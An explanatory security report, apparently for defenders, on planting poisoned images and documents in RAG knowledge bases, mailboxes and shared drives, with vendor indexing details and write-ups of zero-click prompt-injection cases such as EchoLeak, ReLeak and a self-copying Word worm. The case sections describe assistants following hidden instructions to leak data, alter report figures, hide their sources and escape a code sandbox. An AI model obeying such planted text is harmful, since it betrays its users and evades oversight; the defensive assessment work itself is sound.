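# How attackers could plant images in knowledge bases, web indexes and shared drives, and how likely each route is to work

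## How images are retrieved and what a planted one must achieve

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches relevant items from a store and a language model uses them to answer. Developers use RAG because a model's training stops at some date and covers little of any one company's business, while operators can add files to the store at any time. The store, or corpus, may be a company's knowledge base, an index of web pages or a shared drive. Early RAG systems handled only text, but many now also fetch images, including photographs, scanned forms, charts, product pictures and whole PDF pages. A poisoned image is one that somebody adds to a corpus to change what the system says or does. Its chance of working depends on how the system finds images and what it passes to the model.

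### From a question to an answer

In its documentation for Azure AI Search, Microsoft gives the example of an employee who asks how to get an HR form approved, a process whose only authoritative description is a diagram in a PDF.

Most of the work happens before anyone asks. When the PDF enters the corpus, software splits it into pieces, pulls out the diagram and computes an embedding for it. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or image, so that similar items lie close together. The system stores these lists in an index. When the employee types the question, the system computes an embedding for the question as well, and the retriever, the component that ranks corpus items by similarity to the question, compares it with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

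sim(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and drops as they diverge. The retriever returns the *k* highest-ranked items, called the top-k, and the answering model receives them together with the question. Some systems rank the results again first. *MM-POISONRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) attacked a pipeline in which a second model judged whether each of the first few images was relevant to the question and passed on only the best of them.

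The model receives only the top *k* images, perhaps one or five from a corpus that may hold a million. A poisoned image that ranks just below the cut-off has no effect on that answer.

### Three ways to find an image

A typed question and a diagram are different kinds of thing, and developers have three main ways of making them comparable.

In caption-based retrieval, a model writes a text description of each image when the file comes in, and the retriever compares the question with those descriptions, not with the images. Microsoft calls this "image verbalization"; its sample caption reads "Five-step HR access workflow that begins with manager approval." The developer chooses whether the answering model then receives the caption, which it can cite word for word, the original image, or both. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vis-Poison*, a study of attacks through edited photographs,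 note that captions in practical systems can serve retrieval alone, with only the image going to the model. Anyone assessing exposure needs to know which arrangement is in place, because a model that receives only captions gets nothing that the caption leaves out, which can include an attacker's changes.

Shared-embedding retrieval does not need a caption. A matched pair of encoders, one for text and one for images, maps questions and pictures into one space, where the retriever compares them directly. The usual example is CLIP, a model trained to place images near texts that describe them. Microsoft recommends the method for screenshots, product photos and artwork, but warns that it leaves the model without ready text to cite. Developers generally pass the image itself to the answering model, but a vendor's standard tools do not always allow this. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a choice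 between direct embedding and conversion to text. According to AWS's *Choosing your multimodal processing approach*, its built-in answer generation covers only text when a customer picks direct embedding. A poisoned picture could then appear in search results without reaching the answering model, unless the customer's own application passed it on.

Page-image retrieval treats every page of a document as a picture. The usual way to index a PDF is to extract the words, detect the layout, cut the text into chunks and perhaps caption the figures. *ColPali* (2024), the paper that established the page-image approach, replaced that chain with a picture of each page. Its model produces many embeddings per page, each 128 numbers long, and likewise many for the question. The score for question *q* and page *d* is

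LI(*q*, *d*) = Σᵢ maxⱼ ⟨*q*ᵢ, *d*ⱼ⟩

For each fragment *q*ᵢ of the question, the retriever finds the part *d*ⱼ of the page that matches it best, then adds up the scores of those best matches. Parts of the page that match nothing don't lower its score, so a page mostly about something else can still score well if one region fits the question closely. *Towards High-Performance Multimodal Discovery* (2026) describes a digital library that searches textbooks in this way. The library then passes the top pages as pictures to a model that accepts both images and text. This avoids losing content during text extraction, an advantage that *VisRAG* (2024) claims for a similar design. Whoever supplies a page therefore supplies both the words and the figures that the model receives from it.

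None of the three methods has replaced the others. *ViDoRe V3* (Loison, Macé and colleagues, 2026) tested retrievers on 26,000 document pages from ten professional collections and found that those working from page images beat text-based ones of the same size. However, the best results came from a text pipeline with a second, text-based round of ranking. In a much smaller test of 40 questions about company earnings, *Comparison of Text-Based and Image-Based Retrieval in Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) found that answers were better when the system embedded images directly than when it first turned them into text. Microsoft advises many customers to use both captions and direct embeddings. An attacker therefore can't reliably infer a system's design from its age or vendor.

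### False evidence and hidden instructions

According to MITRE's *RAG Poisoning*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, planted content may contain false or misleading information, or instructions for the model.

False information in an image is false visual evidence, typically a photograph edited to support a wrong answer. In the HR case, it might be a copy of the diagram in which the form goes to a different office. Liang and colleagues use the question of how many toes a rooster has, where the attacker changes only the bird's foot. A captioning model has no question to guide it and describes the picture as a whole, so the caption is harmless and the image still ranks well for questions about roosters. When the answering model receives the image with the question about toes, its answer depends on the altered foot. The picture contains no command, and a model that answers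 from it is doing what its developers built it to do. The attack works only if the image reaches the answering model. A system that passes on only the caption "a rooster in a farmyard" would leave out the false toe.

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model will read, in the hope that the model will follow them. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. A model that can read a scanned form can also read an instruction in the scan. Such an instruction can do wider damage than false evidence such as an edited diagram, which can spoil answers about the thing it depicts. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker can make the system do anything it is able to do, such as forwarding emails or leaking private files.

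Planted instructions and planted falsehoods may need different defences. When Liang and colleagues ran a sample through a text-checking filter, it stopped every image-text pair that relied on injected instructions but let most of the edited photographs through. Some attacks use neither a visible falsehood nor a legible command. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) adjusted the pixels of a page image, too slightly to alter its visible content, until the model gave a reply they had chosen. The method was strongest in the white-box setting, where the attacker knows the models' internals, and weaker in the black-box setting, where the attacker does not. Terminology also varies. NIST classifies the poisoning of a knowledge base as indirect prompt injection, even when the planted item contains only a false statement.

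*RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) formally defines corpus poisoning as an attack that works entirely through documents the attacker adds to the knowledge base. The model and the retriever stay unchanged, whereas poisoning training data changes the model itself by slipping examples into the data it learns from.

### Four conditions for harm

Shereen and colleagues, building on earlier work with text, give two conditions for a successful attack: the retriever must return the image for the questions the attacker has chosen, and the image must then make the model produce the response the attacker wants. These conditions are enough in a laboratory, where the researcher adds the image to the corpus by hand. In a deployed system, two other conditions must be met first.

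The image has to enter the corpus. MITRE's *Retrieval Content Crafting* mentions breaking into the system and abusing its normal process for taking in new material. The second route is more interesting for a risk assessment because the attacker needs only a channel that accepts material from outsiders.

The planted image must then survive processing in a form that still carries the false evidence or the instruction. Systems rarely index a file unchanged. *ColPali* describes a common configuration for PDFs that keeps the text and discards figures, images and tables as noise, which would remove any poisoned figure. Processing can also preserve only part of the content, as when a caption mentions the diagram but not the altered step. The best evidence on this condition comes from attacks that use text. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Confundo* that attacks with high published success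 rates became much less effective once an ordinary pipeline had split the documents into chunks, often through the middle of the planted passage.

Next, the retriever has to return the image for a question that somebody actually asks. Ties aside, this happens exactly when fewer than *k* other items in the corpus score higher. Many studies have used setups that make this step easy. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) give examples in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*. The test user asks about the "latest email", which happens to be the malicious one, or the corpus contains only a single malicious text, or the question includes special trigger words. When they put ordinary malicious text into eleven standard collections and used natural questions, the retriever never returned it. They then built a method that gets text retrieved almost every time, so the barrier doesn't protect against a capable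 attacker. An edited photograph has an advantage over ordinary malicious text because the original was already relevant to the question, but the attacker still has to guess the question. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) observes that most existing attacks on image-and-text systems assume access to users' future queries, and Hu and colleagues found that slight rewording could halve the effect of a text attack.

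Last, the image has to change the model's output. This can fail if the model already knows the right answer or if other retrieved items contradict the planted one. The main experiments of both Liang and colleagues and Shereen and colleagues set *k* to 1, so there were no other items to contradict the planted image.

For one planted image and one real question, the chance of harm is the product of four probabilities:

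P(harm) = P(enters) × P(survives | enters) × P(retrieved | enters and survives) × P(changes output | enters, survives and is retrieved)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each factor is calculated only over the cases that met the earlier conditions, so the formula holds even if the conditions influence one another. "Harm" here means a changed output, whether or not the person who reads it believes it.

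Most published attack studies set the first two factors to one. *ToxicRAG* (2026), which covers an attack on text systems, assumes that the attacker can add documents to the corpus and treats whether a real deployment would allow that as outside the scope of its evaluation. Shereen and colleagues mention insiders and public websites as possible ways in, then assume that the image arrives. Hu and colleagues also assume that the planted text gets in, but they do test what processing does to it. Two measures recur in this literature. The retrieval success rate is the share of targeted questions for which the poisoned image is retrieved, and it estimates the third factor. The end-to-end success rate also requires the system to give the attacker's answer, so it estimates the third and fourth factors multiplied together. Neither measures how hard it is to get an image in.

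### Six questions to ask of a route

That missing information has to come from the route, the ordinary channel by which an outsider's image enters a corpus, such as an email attachment or a product listing. It can be found by asking six questions about the route. The first four concern the factors being multiplied, and the last two concern how many real user queries the image could influence.

1. **Who can add items?** The answer may be a handful of employees, any registered seller, anyone who knows an email address, or anyone with a website.

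2. **Do the pixels arrive unaltered?** Shereen and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Resizing or compression could plausibly wipe out a change that small, while an edited diagram would still be an edited diagram.

3. **Does the attacker also control the accompanying text?** Ha and colleagues assume an attacker who supplies image and caption together. In *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) the attacker alters only the text attached to an image and leaves the picture untouched. Liang and colleagues allow no control over text at all. A route that accepts titles, descriptions or file metadata from outsiders is open to all three kinds of attack, provided that the system indexes that text.

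4. **How many items can one attacker add?** Several published attacks need one item per targeted question, so a limit on uploads also limits how many questions an attacker can target. The number matters relative to the size of the corpus as well, which researchers express as the poisoning rate: poisoned items divided by all items after the attack.

5. **How long do the items stay?** MITRE's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* warns that planted instructions may persist for an extended period. Deleting the source file may not be enough. AWS's *Build a knowledge base for multimodal content* describes an optional store that keeps copies of the original files available even after somebody changes or deletes the source.

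6. **Whose questions can they reach?** An attachment in one person's mailbox may affect only that person's assistant. The same image in a company-wide knowledge base can affect every employee who asks about the subject, and in a public web index it can affect strangers.

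## Checking which images a system indexes and in what form

An assessment should start with what the system does to incoming images. If it discards them on arrival, P(survives | enters) is 0 and so is P(harm), however easily an outsider can add an image. A system that keeps only the text it reads in an image is partly exposed, because a written instruction may come through intact, although an edited photograph usually has no effect.

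A system can treat an image file differently from a figure inside a PDF, so one check seldom covers everything it holds. The results of a check also go out of date. Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases, AWS's service for building RAG systems, has an older version that customers configure themselves. According to AWS, that version's connector for crawled websites skips image files. AWS has since launched a managed version, and it says in *Introducing Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base* that the new version's web crawler keeps images embedded in web pages. AWS now recommends the managed version, so a customer who switches may start indexing strangers' images without adding any websites.

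### Image files and figures inside documents

File Search, a tool in Google's Gemini API, stores files and searches them for Gemini models. It indexes images only if the developer, when creating the store, replaces the default text-only embedding model with a multimodal one, which handles both text and images. File Search then embeds the pixels of PNG and JPEG files. It also accepts PDFs and can cite the page an answer came from, but Google does not state whether it embeds the figures on that page, describes them or drops them. An assessor can therefore be sure that a store with a multimodal model indexes a photograph uploaded as a JPEG, but cannot be sure that it indexes the same photograph inside a PDF.

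In the older version of Bedrock, whether and how images are indexed depends on the parser, the software that extracts content from a file. The default parser outputs only text, so it leaves out the figures in a PDF. For documents with figures, AWS's *Parsing options for your data source* recommends either Bedrock Data Automation, a ready-made conversion service, or a general AI model whose extraction instructions the customer can rewrite. Both can process figures in PDFs as well as JPEG and PNG files, and both can save the extracted pictures. If either fails on a file, AWS says Bedrock falls back on the default parser, so the index would presumably contain the file's text but not its pictures.

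AWS's *Multimodal retrieval for Bedrock Knowledge Bases now generally available* (2025) describes another option customers can choose, in which Amazon's Nova embedding model embeds image files directly but Bedrock treats documents as text. An edited diagram would therefore be indexed as an image if it were saved as a PNG, but not if it were inside a PDF.

AWS gives conflicting accounts of how Data Automation processes images. In comparing it with Nova, AWS says in one place that it only reads the text in product images, by optical character recognition (OCR), and in another that it generates descriptions of images. In *Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Basesでマルチモーダル処理がサポートされました*, 村上 (Murakami) tested a preview version, released around AWS's 2024 re:Invent conference, on a PDF. The results suggest that it generates descriptions, since the output gave the colours of a company logo and turned charts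 into tables. The output also left out a footnote, and the system then failed to answer a question about that footnote correctly. AWS may have changed the service since.

Whether a system indexes an image also depends on the image's source. The older version of Bedrock accepts image files only from Amazon's S3 file storage and custom-built sources. It skips those in SharePoint, Confluence (a company wiki) and Salesforce (a customer database), and on crawled websites. According to AWS's *Troubleshooting multimodal knowledge bases*, Data Automation also skips images if the customer created the knowledge base without a place to store media.

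The managed version draws on more sources, with connectors for S3, SharePoint, Confluence, Google Drive, OneDrive and websites listed in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base is now generally available* (2026). By default, the service locates regions of each document and sends them to AI models, which extract data and write captions. In *I tried building multimodal RAG for images, audio, and video*, Katagiri (2026) found that image extraction from PDF, Word and PowerPoint files was already selected on the setup screen. Katagiri had added a screenshot about Amazon Bedrock to a PowerPoint slide, and a question about Bedrock retrieved that slide. Customers who set up the service through code have an optional setting for image extraction, but AWS's *Connect a data source* doesn't state its default. AWS's launch material mentions images but doesn't explain how the service handles standalone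 image files.

A managed knowledge base can also use a multimodal embedding model, in which case the service sends files straight to the model without turning them into text, according to AWS. However, the edition of AWS's *Customize ingestion for a data source* for its separate European cloud allows only the default method. Customers should check the edition for their own region.

A customer who configures Azure AI Search by hand has to turn on image extraction, and Microsoft charges extra for it. The customer then chooses captions, pixel embeddings or both. A Microsoft sample configuration for files in its cloud storage turns captioning on. These methods apply to images that the service extracts from documents, and there is little evidence about standalone image files. When Rana (2025) asked about them on Microsoft's Q&A forum, a volunteer moderator replied that Azure AI Search does not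 embed such files directly and that the customer has to caption them first. A forum answer is weak evidence, so a customer should test whether this is true.

### What the answering model receives

The way a system searches for images does not determine whether the answering model receives them. In the older version of Bedrock, when a customer converts images to text, the system searches that text and then puts any images it retrieves into the answering model's prompt, according to AWS's *Query a knowledge base and generate responses based off the retrieved data*. With pixel embedding, the text-only answer function leaves the images out. AWS's *Testing and querying multimodal knowledge bases* also specifies an empty text field for them, so the model receives no text about them either. An edited photograph is therefore more dangerous when this version searches by text.

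Bedrock's optional content filters, called guardrails, check the user's question and the model's answer but not the retrieved items, so they would not inspect a poisoned image before it reaches the model.

Azure AI Search has a preview feature called image serving, which stores the pictures from documents and adds them to the prompt when they are relevant to an answer. Without it, whether the model receives the pictures depends on the customer's application. Google's File Search lets developers download the exact image that the model referred to in an answer. This implies that the model received the image, though Google does not say so explicitly.

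| Service and setting | Image files | Images inside documents | Does the answering model see the picture? | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File Search, default | No pixel embedding | Not stated | Not stated | Google, undated |
| File Search, multimodal model | Embeds pixels | Not stated | Implied, not stated | Google, undated |
| Bedrock, default parser | Not among the listed file types | Dropped; text only | No | AWS, undated |
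| Bedrock, conversion to text | Extracts text; AWS inconsistent on descriptions | The same, for PDFs | Yes, if Bedrock has stored and retrieved it | AWS, undated |
| Bedrock, pixel embedding | Embeds pixels | Treats documents as text | Not through the built-in answer function | AWS, undated; launch notice November 2025 |
| Bedrock managed, default | Not explained | Extracts data and writes captions | Not stated | AWS, June 2026 |
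| Bedrock managed, multimodal model | Sends file to embedding model | Sends file to embedding model | Not stated | AWS, undated |
| Azure AI Search, captions | Unclear; forum answer only | Writes captions | With image serving, or if the customer's application passes it on | Microsoft, undated |
| Azure AI Search, pixel embedding | Unclear | Embeds pixels | As above | Microsoft, undated |

Most of these are reference pages that the vendors can revise without notice, so an assessor should save a dated copy of whatever the assessment relies on.

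The table does not show how Microsoft 365 Copilot, Gemini in Google Drive, or ChatGPT's file search and connectors to outside storage handle images, because these are separate products from the ones it covers. An assessor cannot infer from the settings of Azure AI Search what Copilot does with a picture in SharePoint or OneDrive, or from File Search how Gemini treats one in Google Drive. An assessor should treat each assistant's handling of images as unknown until the vendor's current documentation or a direct test settles it. Different products can treat even the same SharePoint folder differently. The older version of Bedrock skips the folder's image files, while the managed version can caption the figures in its documents.

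### How processing changes an attack

Systems that do index images usually alter them first. Each alteration weakens some attacks and leaves others alone.

**Resizing and recompression** weaken faint pixel changes like those of Shereen and colleagues more than visible edits. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels and JPEG compression discards fine detail, so an instruction written in tiny letters may also become illegible. Azure AI Search puts every extracted image through a "normalization" step that customers can't switch off. However, a system may alter one copy of an image and keep another. The older version of Bedrock can store the original file, so even if a system shrinks images before embedding them, an assessor still has to ask which copy the answering model gets. Resizing can also help an attacker. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated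 this with images whose hidden instructions became visible only after resizing.

**Text extraction** keeps only the text in an image. It defeats an edited photograph unless the edit changes words or numbers, such as the dose on a medicine label. It also defeats pixel changes aimed at the answering model, as long as the system doesn't pass on the original image too. A legible instruction survives as ordinary text, but a text filter can then inspect it, which gives the defender some help.

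**Captioning** makes small edits to an image less effective when a general description would leave them out. This protection is less dependable than with text extraction, because a caption may happen to mention the altered detail. Captioning also gives the attacker a second model to target, the one that captions the image when it arrives. An instruction written in the image could lead that model to produce a false caption, which the system would store and reuse for every later question. The stored caption would expose even customers whose answering model never sees images.

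The effect of **duplicate removal** depends on how strictly the system compares images. A check for identical files stops an attacker from filling the top-k results with copies of one image, but changing a single pixel in each copy defeats it. A check for near-duplicates could match an edited photograph with the genuine one. The system then rejects the forgery if it keeps the older image, but replaces the original with the forgery if it keeps the newer one. Google doesn't describe a duplicate check for File Search, so an assessor can't count on one there.

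**Size limits** exclude few attacks, because an ordinary photograph fits within them. File Search accepts images of up to 4K by 4K pixels. For pixel embedding in Azure AI Search, Microsoft requires files under 20 megabytes and images larger than 10 by 10 and smaller than 16,000 by 16,000 pixels. Microsoft's *Image Analysis cognitive skill*, which produces captions and tags, has a tighter limit of 4 megabytes. Such a limit can help an attacker by excluding the genuine image. If the genuine scan of a form is 6 megabytes and an attacker's edited copy is 1 megabyte, only the edited copy gets a caption that a question about the form can match.

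Deleting a poisoned file does not always remove the data indexed from it. File Search deletes the uploaded file after 48 hours but keeps the indexed data until the customer deletes it or Google retires the embedding model. Managed Bedrock has an optional safeguard against accidental mass deletion, which skips a synchronisation's deletions if they exceed a set share of the index, 15% by default. If an attacker had planted 200 images in a store that now holds 1,000 items, and an administrator removed all 200 from the source folder, the deletions would make up 20% of the index. With the safeguard on, the next synchronisation would skip them and the poisoned images would stay searchable.

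### The same edited photograph indexed in two ways

Suppose a factory's maintenance staff ask an assistant about their equipment. The corpus contains a photograph of a feed pump with a bypass valve. The valve's handle lies across the pipe, so the valve is closed, as it should be in normal running. An attacker adds a copy in which the handle lies along the pipe, so the valve appears open. Someone then asks, "Should the bypass valve on the feed pump be open or closed?"

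Under caption-only indexing, a model describes the edited photograph when the system ingests it, perhaps as "a blue feed pump with a red-handled bypass valve on a concrete base". This caption shares "feed pump" and "bypass valve" with the question, so it probably ranks high. But it would fit the genuine photograph equally well, because it doesn't mention the position of the handle. The answering model receives only the caption, so the attack fails even though the retriever has returned the poisoned image. The model has to answer from other documents or give no answer.

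If the captioning model had written "with its bypass valve open", the false detail would have reached the answering model as text it could quote. A customer who asks for more detailed captions will get better answers from genuine pictures, but the captions will also preserve more of an attacker's edits.

A system that embeds pixels directly uses no caption. The edit covers a small part of the picture, so the genuine and edited photographs have similar embeddings and match the same questions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a question has a cosine similarity of 0.31 with the genuine photograph and 0.30 with the edited one, and that all other images score lower. If the retriever returns one image (*k* = 1), it returns the genuine photograph and the attack fails. If *k* is 2, it returns both, and the answering model may receive two pictures that contradict each other. If the factory never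 had a genuine photograph, the edited one ranks first.

The attack also requires an application that passes the retrieved picture to the model, which Bedrock's built-in answer function does not do. With such an application, the model could answer that the valve should be open because the picture shows the handle in line with the pipe.

Many systems combine the two methods, using captions to search and the original picture to answer. Bedrock can do this when it converts pictures to text, and so can Azure AI Search with image serving. The factory would be more exposed with such a system than with caption-only indexing, because the answering model would receive the picture showing the altered valve.

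## Email attachments and shared folders

Anyone who knows an employee's email address can send a file to their mailbox. If the employee's AI assistant searches that mailbox, the sender may have added the file to the assistant's corpus without access to the company's systems. Shared drives are harder for a stranger to write to, but a file planted there can reach many more people.

Since 2025, security researchers have published six attacks in which a planted email or document changed what a workplace assistant did. None involved a retrieved image, but they are the most direct evidence of how outside material reaches these assistants, and they help show which parts of an image attack remain unproved.

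### From an outside sender to a mailbox index

In the factory example, suppose the attacker poses as the pump's supplier and emails a maintenance technician the edited photograph, which shows the pump with its valve handle turned. The company's mail filter checks for spam and malicious code, but the photograph contains no code and a single polite message doesn't look much like spam, so the filter will probably deliver it. The assistant's indexing software can then process the message even if the technician never opens it.

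The sender of an email can attach a picture as a file, put it inside an attached PDF or paste it into the message, and in each case the mail system stores the picture with the message. If the sender instead links to a picture on an outside server, the mailbox stores only the link, and the picture enters the index only if the indexing software downloads it.

Products differ in which of these pictures they index, and much more is known about how they use text. According to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Microsoft 365 Copilot can draw on the user's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history when it answers. Zenity Labs' *How Copilot Reads Your Emails and Teams Messages* reports that emails and Teams messages become part of the model's prompt. Embrace The Red's *Copirate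 365 at DEF CON* points out that this material includes emails and shared documents from people the company has no reason to trust.

### From an outside collaborator to a drive index

An outside collaborator can share a file from their own account. The file appears among the recipient's shared files but stays in the collaborator's storage, where the collaborator can keep editing it. An attacker could share a genuine photograph of the pump, wait until the technician has looked at it, and then replace it with the edited one. If the assistant indexes the file again, it picks up the new version. An email attachment doesn't allow this, because the mailbox keeps the copy that arrived.

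Alternatively, the company can let the collaborator add files to one of its own folders. A pump supplier might have permission to upload manuals to an "Equipment documentation" folder. Anything the supplier uploads inherits the folder's permissions and sits beside the company's own files, and the indexing software collects it at the next synchronisation.

The success of an attack through a file shared from outside depends largely on whether the file enters the index before the recipient accepts or opens it. Two of the published attacks suggest that it can. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that sharing a document with the victim was enough. SC Media lists a Google document shared with the victim as one way into Google's Gemini Enterprise. Microsoft says that Copilot Chat suggests files to add to a prompt based partly on whether someone has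 opened, changed or shared them. A file that a stranger has only shared might therefore qualify, though Microsoft's notice doesn't address that case.

### How permission checks limit a planted file

Workplace assistants generally answer with the permissions of the person asking. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) explains that Copilot works as the signed-in user and can reach everything in Microsoft 365 that the user can. The retriever returns only items the user may open, so a planted image can affect a user's answers only if that user could have opened the image directly.

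This check keeps confidential files from people who shouldn't read them, but it doesn't screen files by author. The technician is allowed to open every message in their own mailbox, so the attacker's email always passes.

The check does limit how far the damage spreads. The expected number of changed answers in a month is

*H* = Σ *n*(*u*) × *P*(*u*)

where the sum runs over everyone who can open the image, *n*(*u*) is the number of questions *u* asks in a month that the image could affect, and *P*(*u*) is the chance that such a question retrieves the image and gets a changed answer. Take invented figures of two questions a month and a chance of 0.1. With the photograph only in the technician's mailbox, *H* is 0.2, or one wrong answer every five months. If the technician saves it to a folder that 40 colleagues with similar questions can open, the technician among them, *H* is 8 a month. The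 attacker has done nothing more.

Saving an attachment to a team folder separates it from the email that showed where it came from. Some companies save attachments automatically, for example by filing every invoice or job application that arrives at a certain address, so an attacker's file can reach the folder without an employee making a mistake. Forwarding an email puts a separate copy in each recipient's mailbox, and deleting the original doesn't remove those copies. The forwarded message also comes from a colleague's address, which can defeat a control that sorts mail by sender. A group address, such as the maintenance team's, delivers one outside email to everybody on the list.

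Broad sharing has the largest effect. An employee may open a folder to the whole company instead of naming individual colleagues, and anything later added to that folder becomes available to everyone's assistant. The effect of sharing by link is less clear, because a product may leave a file out of search results for people who could open it through a link but never have. An assessor should test this with an ordinary account.

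A company that builds its own assistant has to reproduce the permission check itself. Developers may connect the assistant to a drive through a single service account that can read everything. Unless the index also records who may open each file, an image in any project folder can influence answers for the entire company. Even with that record, if the software picks the top-k results before removing those the user can't open, a planted image could still displace a genuine one, and the model would receive fewer images than it should.

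### Outsiders, guests and insiders

Outsiders, who have no account with the company and no access to its folders, depend on channels that accept material from strangers. These are mainly email, calendar invitations and file shares, but chat can be another. Bargury (2024), in slides for the Black Hat security conference, pointed out that Teams users could message people in other organisations and that those messages reached Copilot.

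A guest is an outsider to whom the company has given access to particular folders or sites. A guest's upload goes into the company's own storage and reaches everyone who can open the folder, so one careless or compromised supplier is more dangerous than a stranger with an email account. Guests can often replace existing files as well as add new ones. A guest who overwrote the genuine pump photograph would remove the image most likely to outrank or contradict the forgery.

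An insider is an employee, or an attacker who has taken over an employee's account. Insiders can write to any folder the employee's job requires, perhaps including those that hold the official manuals everyone consults. Few of the controls aimed at outside content would affect them.

The six questions have these answers for the two routes:

| Question | Email attachment | Shared folder |
|---|---|---|
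| Who can add items? | Anyone with the address, subject to mail filtering | Outsiders can share their own files with a user; guests and insiders can write to folders that give them editing rights |
| Do the pixels arrive unaltered? | Usually, for attached files; mail programs may shrink pasted pictures | Usually, because drives store files as uploaded |
| Does the attacker control the accompanying text? | Yes: subject, message, file name and any text in the document | Yes for the file name and any text in the document; usually not for the folder name or neighbouring files |
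| How many items can one attacker add? | Many, until sending limits or spam filters intervene | An outsider can share many files; a guest can upload up to the storage limit, though colleagues may notice |
| How long do they stay? | Until the recipient or a retention rule deletes them; forwarded copies last separately | Until someone deletes them or the owner stops sharing |
| Whose questions can they reach? | The recipient's, or those of everyone on a mailing list | Those of everyone who can open the folder |

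A company's own settings can change any of these usual answers. An email sender also controls the text, which may help even if the image itself ranks poorly. If an assistant retrieves an email because its text matches the question, and then gives the model the attachments too, the attacker would only have to write a message that ranks well. None of the six published attacks tested this with an image, so an assessor should try it.

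### Attacks in which the assistant retrieved the content

The clearest evidence about the mailbox route comes from EchoLeak, which Ravia's team found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could send an email from any address, and the recipient didn't have to open it. When the recipient later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email and followed instructions in its text. It could then send the attacker anything in the model's context, including earlier conversation and files it had fetched for the user. Researchers call such attacks "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to click on anything, but the victim still has to ask a question that retrieves the planted item.

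Ravia made Copilot more likely to retrieve the planted email by making it long and covering many workplace topics, and Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics. Microsoft's classifiers were meant to stop planted instructions from reaching the model, but they missed the email because it read like a message to a person. Ravia's team knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. The attack could also stop Copilot from citing the email, so the user had little reason to suspect it. Abdullahi (2025) reported in *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* that Microsoft had mitigated the flaw, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

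A similar flaw, GeminiJack, affected Google's Gemini Enterprise, a set of corporate assistant tools, and Vertex AI Search, a platform for building search applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, the security company Noma found it in June 2025 and reported it to Google the same day. The attacker could put instructions in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document that took effect when the victim ran a relevant search. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* reports that the attacker only had to send the item, and that Google has since fixed the flaw. Calendar invitations are easy to overlook in an assessment because few people think of a calendar as a place where strangers can put text.

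*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot on 3 December 2026. The findings come from the team that discovered EchoLeak, whose firm the security company Cato Networks had by then bought. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each attack began when Copilot retrieved an unread email while answering an ordinary work question and followed the instructions hidden in it. One attack sent data out through an image address, another through a file that Copilot had created, and the third through Copilot's tool for running code. Microsoft has patched all three, and Cato knows of no customers affected.

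Microsoft had more than a year between EchoLeak and ReLeak to improve its defences, but an outsider's email could still get into Copilot's context and direct it. Judging by Faisal's descriptions, Microsoft's patches closed the specific routes by which data left the company. That protects confidential files but may do little against a planted falsehood, because an attacker who wants the technician to open the wrong valve doesn't need to get any data out.

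### Attacks in which a user chose the document

In *Context Collapse, Part 3*, published on the blog En Klype Salt in July 2026, the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy described instructions in a Word document that copy themselves into other documents. In Måløy's example, an employee downloads a market analysis from a compromised website and uses it as a source for a financial report that Copilot will draft. Hidden text in the analysis makes Copilot change figures in the report and copy the hidden text into it. A colleague who later uses the report as a source spreads the instructions further, even if the original file is gone.

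The employee in that example selected the file, so retrieval played no part. The result still matters for shared folders because, after the first copy, the carrier is a genuine employee report stored with the company's other reports. Any control that looks for outside authors would treat it as internal.

Microsoft tried two mitigations. The first, in April, stopped the original wording of the attack, but Måløy got a new version working within a week. The second, in July, upgraded the underlying model, but Måløy reproduced the attack the next day on an even newer model. The attack still worked when Måløy published on 28 July, which was 144 days after the first report to Microsoft, according to *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026).

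*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack that began when a user asked Copilot about a malicious document. Hidden text in the document led Copilot to run code that escaped its isolated environment. The attacker could then keep sending Copilot prompts and reading the answers, with access to the victim's Microsoft 365 data, which is far worse than a wrong answer. Because the scenario starts with the user already asking about the document, it is weak evidence about how such a file would arrive.

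Reports disagree about how the attacker's document reached ChatGPT in AgentFlayer, a 2025 demonstration against ChatGPT's connectors. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* explains that these connectors link ChatGPT to outside services such as Google Drive and SharePoint so that it can search a user's files. According to The Decoder, the victim only had to have the document shared with them, so the drive itself was the way in. In Hackread's *AgentFlayer 0-click exploit abuses ChatGPT Connectors to Steal 3rd-party app data*, the attacker waits for the user to upload the document, and so has to persuade someone to handle it. Both report that invisible text carried the instructions. An assessor relying on this case would need to check Zenity's own demonstration to settle the point.

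| Case | How the content entered | How it reached the model | What carried it | Fix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 (CVE-2025-32711) | Email from any sender | Retrieval | Text | Microsoft mitigated it | Ravia; Abdullahi |
| AgentFlayer, 2025 | Document shared with the victim or uploaded by them; reports differ | Disputed | Hidden text | Confirm with OpenAI | The Decoder; Hackread |
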